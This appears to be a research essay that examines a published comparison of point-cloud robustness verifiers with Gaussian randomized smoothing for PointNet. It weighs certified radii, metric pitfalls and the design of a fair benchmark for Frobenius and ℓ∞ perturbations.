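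A certificate against independent point shifts also covers rotations, but only through small angles. Inside the unit sphere, a rotation of 0.57° moves no point by more than 0.01, so a box certificate at ε = 0.01 covers all such rotations. TPC's certificates for tapering and general rotation also cover some independent shifts, because they rely on noise added to the coordinates. In the tapering example with 64 points, using 17 copies instead of 9 would leave a Frobenius radius of 0.05 for independent shifts around every tapered cloud.

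Real networks show the same difference. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much a network's feature vector changes between a mild and a severe perturbation, as a drop in cosine similarity. For the rotation-invariant network RIConv, the drop was practically zero under rotation about the vertical axis but 0.447 under independent noise. PointNet's drop was larger under rotation (0.259) than under noise (0.143).

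The ranking of verifier and smoothing also changes. For independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate, Chu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 64.4% for TPC at 64 points, against 70.9% for 3DCertify with an interval-trained PointNet. At 256 points, the figures are 47.0% and 67.0%. TPC has to cover the whole box of allowed shifts with a Frobenius ball, whose radius must grow from 0.14 to 0.28 between these two sizes. 3DCertify works with the box directly, and its network was trained for this kind of perturbation.

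## The published comparison of 3DVerifier with Gaussian smoothing

Only one publication, by Schuchardt and colleagues, appears to compare a PointNet verifier with smoothing for independent shifts measured in the Frobenius distance, and it does so in one paragraph of an appendix. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that a certificate for a permutation-invariant classifier extends to the correspondence distance whichever method produced it, and they use 3DVerifier as an example of a method other than smoothing. They did not run 3DVerifier themselves, but took an average ℓ2 radius of 0.959 from the tables of Mu and colleagues and compared it with their own smoothing results for PointNet and DGCNN, which reach 0.8.

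They take the larger radius to suggest that specialised verifiers for more architectures are a promising direction. They also argue, on grounds that don't depend on the numerical results, that smoothing remains valuable as a general-purpose method, because 3DVerifier cannot certify DGCNN or other point-cloud architectures.

### An average against a maximum

The 0.959 is an average over correctly classified clouds from a sample of 100, while the 0.8 is the largest radius that smoothing can return at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 votes. Comparing an average with a maximum favours smoothing, because smoothing's average must be below its maximum. If misclassified clouds count as radius zero, 3DVerifier's average falls to about 0.77, and the smoothed PointNet's average at σ = 0.25 is at most 0.60. So if 0.959 is correct, the verifier has the larger average.

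But the largest radius that smoothing can certify depends on the settings. With the same number of votes, σ = 0.30 would raise it from 0.80 to 0.96, at some cost in accuracy. At σ = 0.25, reaching 0.96 would take about 110,000 votes per cloud. Collecting them would take little time compared with 3DVerifier, which needs about 21 minutes per cloud for a ten-step search on a CPU. At the speed that Schuchardt and colleagues report for an older GPU, smoothing could collect about 7 million votes from PointNet in 21 minutes, which would raise the maximum to 1.19. The extra votes would help only with clouds on which the votes are almost unanimous.

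The average is also a poor guide to how many clouds the verifier can certify at a useful radius. The smallest radius included in the 0.959 average is 0.006, and a few very large radii could account for most of it.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues also found that training methods for image classifiers raise this average while making the networks less robust on hard inputs. By focusing on easy inputs, they reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on all the data.

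3DVerifier's average is even easier to inflate because it excludes misclassified clouds. A network that always predicts "chair" would have an unlimited average radius, although it classifies only one of the 40 classes correctly.

### How the networks differ

The two PointNets have similar designs, but the last shared layer outputs 1,024 features in the smoothed network and 512 in the one whose layers Mu and colleagues list.

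The training procedures differ more. Schuchardt and colleagues added noise and rescaled every training cloud by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25, whereas Mu and colleagues mention no training for robustness. The smoothing results cover all 2,468 test clouds and five training runs, while the 0.959 comes from one network.

The most robust smoothed PointNet is also less accurate than the verified network, at 75.5% against 80.2%. A fairer comparison uses the smoothed PointNet at σ = 0.2, which is more than 80% accurate. This widens the published gap, because that network's largest certifiable radius is only 0.64.

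The comparison also depends on the choice of network. Schuchardt and colleagues picked the one closest to their own, with max pooling and 1,024 points. Among the nine-layer networks with T-Nets and max pooling, the average ℓ2 radius is 0.897 for 64 points, 0.272 for 512 and 0.959 for 1,024. Mu and colleagues do not explain why the radius falls so sharply and then recovers. The 512-point network is the most accurate of the three, at 84.6%, and its radius is well below 0.8.

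### What remains without the 0.959

The 0.959 figure is too uncertain to support a conclusion because 3DVerifier's tables are inconsistent and the scale of its point clouds is not stated. Mu and colleagues also certified a five-layer PointNet without a T-Net, again with 1,024 points and max pooling. Its average ℓ2 radius is 0.0393, about a twentieth of smoothing's maximum.

Smoothing needs little agreement among the votes to match that radius. At σ = 0.25, a cloud reaches a radius of 0.0393 if about 58% of the 10,000 votes agree. At σ = 0.05, where the smoothed PointNet is 88.0% accurate, just under 80% must agree.

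A tighter verifier could improve on 0.0393, but it could not certify an average above 0.276 on the attacked clouds, because projected gradient descent fooled the same network with shifts of that average size. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 certifies 0.276 for any cloud whose winning label has a probability of at least 86.6%. To reach 0.8, a verifier would need a more robust network as well as better bounds.

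These attack sizes also suggest that the 0.0393 and the smoothing radii are on roughly the same scale. Xiang and colleagues needed an average shift of 0.30 to fool PointNet, close to the 0.276 here. They used a different attack and network, so the agreement is only a rough check.

The second conclusion holds without the 0.959, because it depends on which architectures each method can handle. The theoretical point that the comparison was meant to illustrate also holds. But the 0.959 was the only number in the comparison that supported specialised verifiers, and the remaining ℓ2 results favour smoothing. Results for point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations are better evidence for verifiers.

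### Published results on a common scale

A Frobenius ball of radius $r$ contains a box of half-width $r/\sqrt{3N}$. At 1,024 points, a smoothing radius of 0.8 therefore guarantees that the label does not change if every coordinate moves by up to 0.0144. 3DCertify certified most clouds against shifts of 0.01 after interval-bound training, so the two methods are much closer on this scale than in a direct comparison of 0.8 with 0.01.

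The next table shows what smoothing at σ = 0.25 would need to match a box of half-width 0.01. The vote share is the lower confidence bound, so the observed share must be slightly higher. The last column is the accuracy of the interval-trained PointNets with max pooling, multiplied by the share of correctly classified clouds that Lorenz and colleagues certified.

| Points | Frobenius radius needed | Vote share needed (%) | 3DCertify, certified accuracy (%) |
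|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.14 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 86.6 | 67.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 98.7 | – |
| 2,048 | 0.78 | 99.91 | 73.5 |

Certifying the box by smoothing requires only a clear majority of the 10,000 votes at 64 points, but about 9,900 at 1,024 points. The smoothed PointNets at σ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 could not certify the box for any cloud, because their largest possible radii, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48, are too small. At 2,048 points and σ = 0.25, all 10,000 votes would have to agree.

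Lorenz and colleagues did not test these shifts at 1,024 points, but their results at 256 and 2,048 suggest a certified accuracy of roughly 70%. The smoothed PointNet at σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 75.5% at radius zero, and this can only fall as the radius grows to 0.55. To match the verifier, it would need a nearly unanimous vote on almost every cloud it classifies correctly. This seems unlikely, although denser clouds may tolerate more noise, which would allow a larger σ.

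The box is a demanding test for smoothing because an attacker can use its corners. At 1,024 points, a random shift within the box has a Frobenius norm of about 0.32, while a shift to a corner has a norm of 0.55. Attacks that move every coordinate by the full ε, following the sign of the gradient, move the point cloud directly to a corner.

Converting in the other direction reverses the ranking, because a box certificate at 0.01 guarantees a Frobenius radius of only 0.01.

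For networks without T-Nets, how 3DVerifier compares with smoothing again depends on the norm. On the 1,024-point network, its average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0135 is close to the maximum of 0.0144 that smoothing can guarantee, but its ℓ2 radius of 0.0393 is 20 times smaller than smoothing's maximum in that norm.

### What training leaves open

The interval-trained PointNets are a better match for smoothing than the network used for the 0.959 result. Lorenz and colleagues scaled their clouds into the unit sphere, as Schuchardt and colleagues did. The accuracies are also similar, at 77% to 79% for the interval-trained networks and 75.5% for smoothing at σ = 0.25. But Lorenz and colleagues rotated every cloud by a random angle about the vertical axis, which makes classification harder, and their networks have no T-Nets.

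Each network was also trained for the kind of perturbation on which it does well, so differences in training, rather than in the certification methods, could partly explain why the ranking reverses.

Swapping the networks would separate the two effects, but no such results appear to have been published. A verifier would probably certify few clouds on a noise-trained PointNet, because training with noise does not push the weights towards values that make the bounds tight. Even with adversarial training, 3DCertify's certified share was only 3.2% at 256 points with max pooling. Smoothing an interval-trained PointNet would probably also work badly, because that network was trained only for shifts of about 0.01 per coordinate, and noise with σ = 0.05 is typically several times larger.

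It is also unknown how large a Frobenius radius a verifier could certify after suitable training, but it could be far larger than the 0.01 that follows from the box. Running 3DVerifier's ℓ2 calculation on the networks from Lorenz and colleagues would be a simple first step.

### Later papers

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated or disputed the comparison, or to have run a verifier and Gaussian smoothing on the same PointNet for independent shifts. The closest is TPC's comparison with 3DCertify, which used different networks. There too, smoothing lost more certified accuracy than the verifier as the clouds grew, which fits the conversion above.

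Other papers compare their methods with only one of the two families. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* compares its verifier with others on PointNet. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* uses Gaussian smoothing as the certified baseline for its method, FreqCert, and does not mention 3DVerifier in its review of earlier certificates. The paper calls FreqCert the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous ℓ2 perturbations, although the 3DVerifier paper and Schuchardt and Günnemann's work had both presented such certificates in 2022.

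The FreqCert paper also argues that smoothing cannot reliably certify point clouds, because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or trigger different preprocessing, such as outlier removal. This objection is mistaken, because neighbour searches and outlier filters can be part of the base classifier. The smoothing theorem needs a fixed number of input coordinates, but this excludes only attacks that add or delete points.

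The same paper defines robustness with a separate limit on each point's shift, but its radius formula adds up the shifts of several points. Any new comparison should state whether its ℓ2 radius applies to each point or to the whole cloud.

### A fair test

A fair test would run both methods on the same clouds, scaled into the unit sphere and sampled at 64, 256 and 1,024 points. For most purposes, 500 test clouds would be enough. At a certified accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 clouds and 4.6 with 100.

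Both methods should certify the same PointNet architecture, once with a T-Net and once without. The verifier's network would be trained with interval bounds and the smoothed network with Gaussian noise, with the settings tuned until both classifiers reach the same accuracy on unperturbed clouds, say 80%. The smoothed classifier's accuracy is that of its vote, with abstentions counted as errors. Each method should also certify the other's network, to show how much of any difference comes from training. DGCNN can appear only in the smoothing results, so it should be left out of the ranking.

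The test should measure both Frobenius and ℓ∞ perturbations, since each method has an advantage in one of them. For each distance, it should report certified accuracy over a range of radii, with every test cloud in the denominator. Sun and colleagues recommend a different measure for smoothing, the distribution of the base model's accuracy on noisy data, but a verifier doesn't produce this measure. Attacks on both classifiers at the same radii would show how much room for improvement remains. For smoothing, the attacks must target the vote rather than the base network.

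Several details could otherwise decide the result:

- The verifier must rule out all 39 wrong classes, use a sound rule for max pooling and treat the ℓ2 radius as a whole-cloud budget.
- Smoothing must use one fixed σ for each curve, not the best σ for each cloud.
- Smoothing should take account of the runner-up. Schuchardt and Günnemann point out that comparing the winner with the second most likely class gives a tighter certificate than requiring more than half the votes. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the radius at σ = 0.25 rises from 0.06 to 0.19, ignoring sampling error.
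- Both methods should have the same time on the same hardware, including training, and the results should include the cost of each prediction.

The computing time is manageable. At the speed Mu and colleagues report, a ten-step ℓ2 search on 500 clouds of 1,024 points would take about a week on one CPU. The searches for different clouds are independent, so several machines could share them. Smoothing with 10,000 votes per cloud would take about 17 minutes on the older GPU, which leaves time for more votes. The code for 3DCertify and 3DVerifier is public, and Schuchardt and colleagues said they would release theirs.

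The existing results suggest that the verifier would perform better for ℓ∞ perturbations, especially on larger clouds, and smoothing for Frobenius perturbations at 1,024 points. If the verifier also certified more clouds than smoothing at some useful Frobenius radius, that result would support the first conclusion of Schuchardt and colleagues, which the 0.959 figure cannot support.
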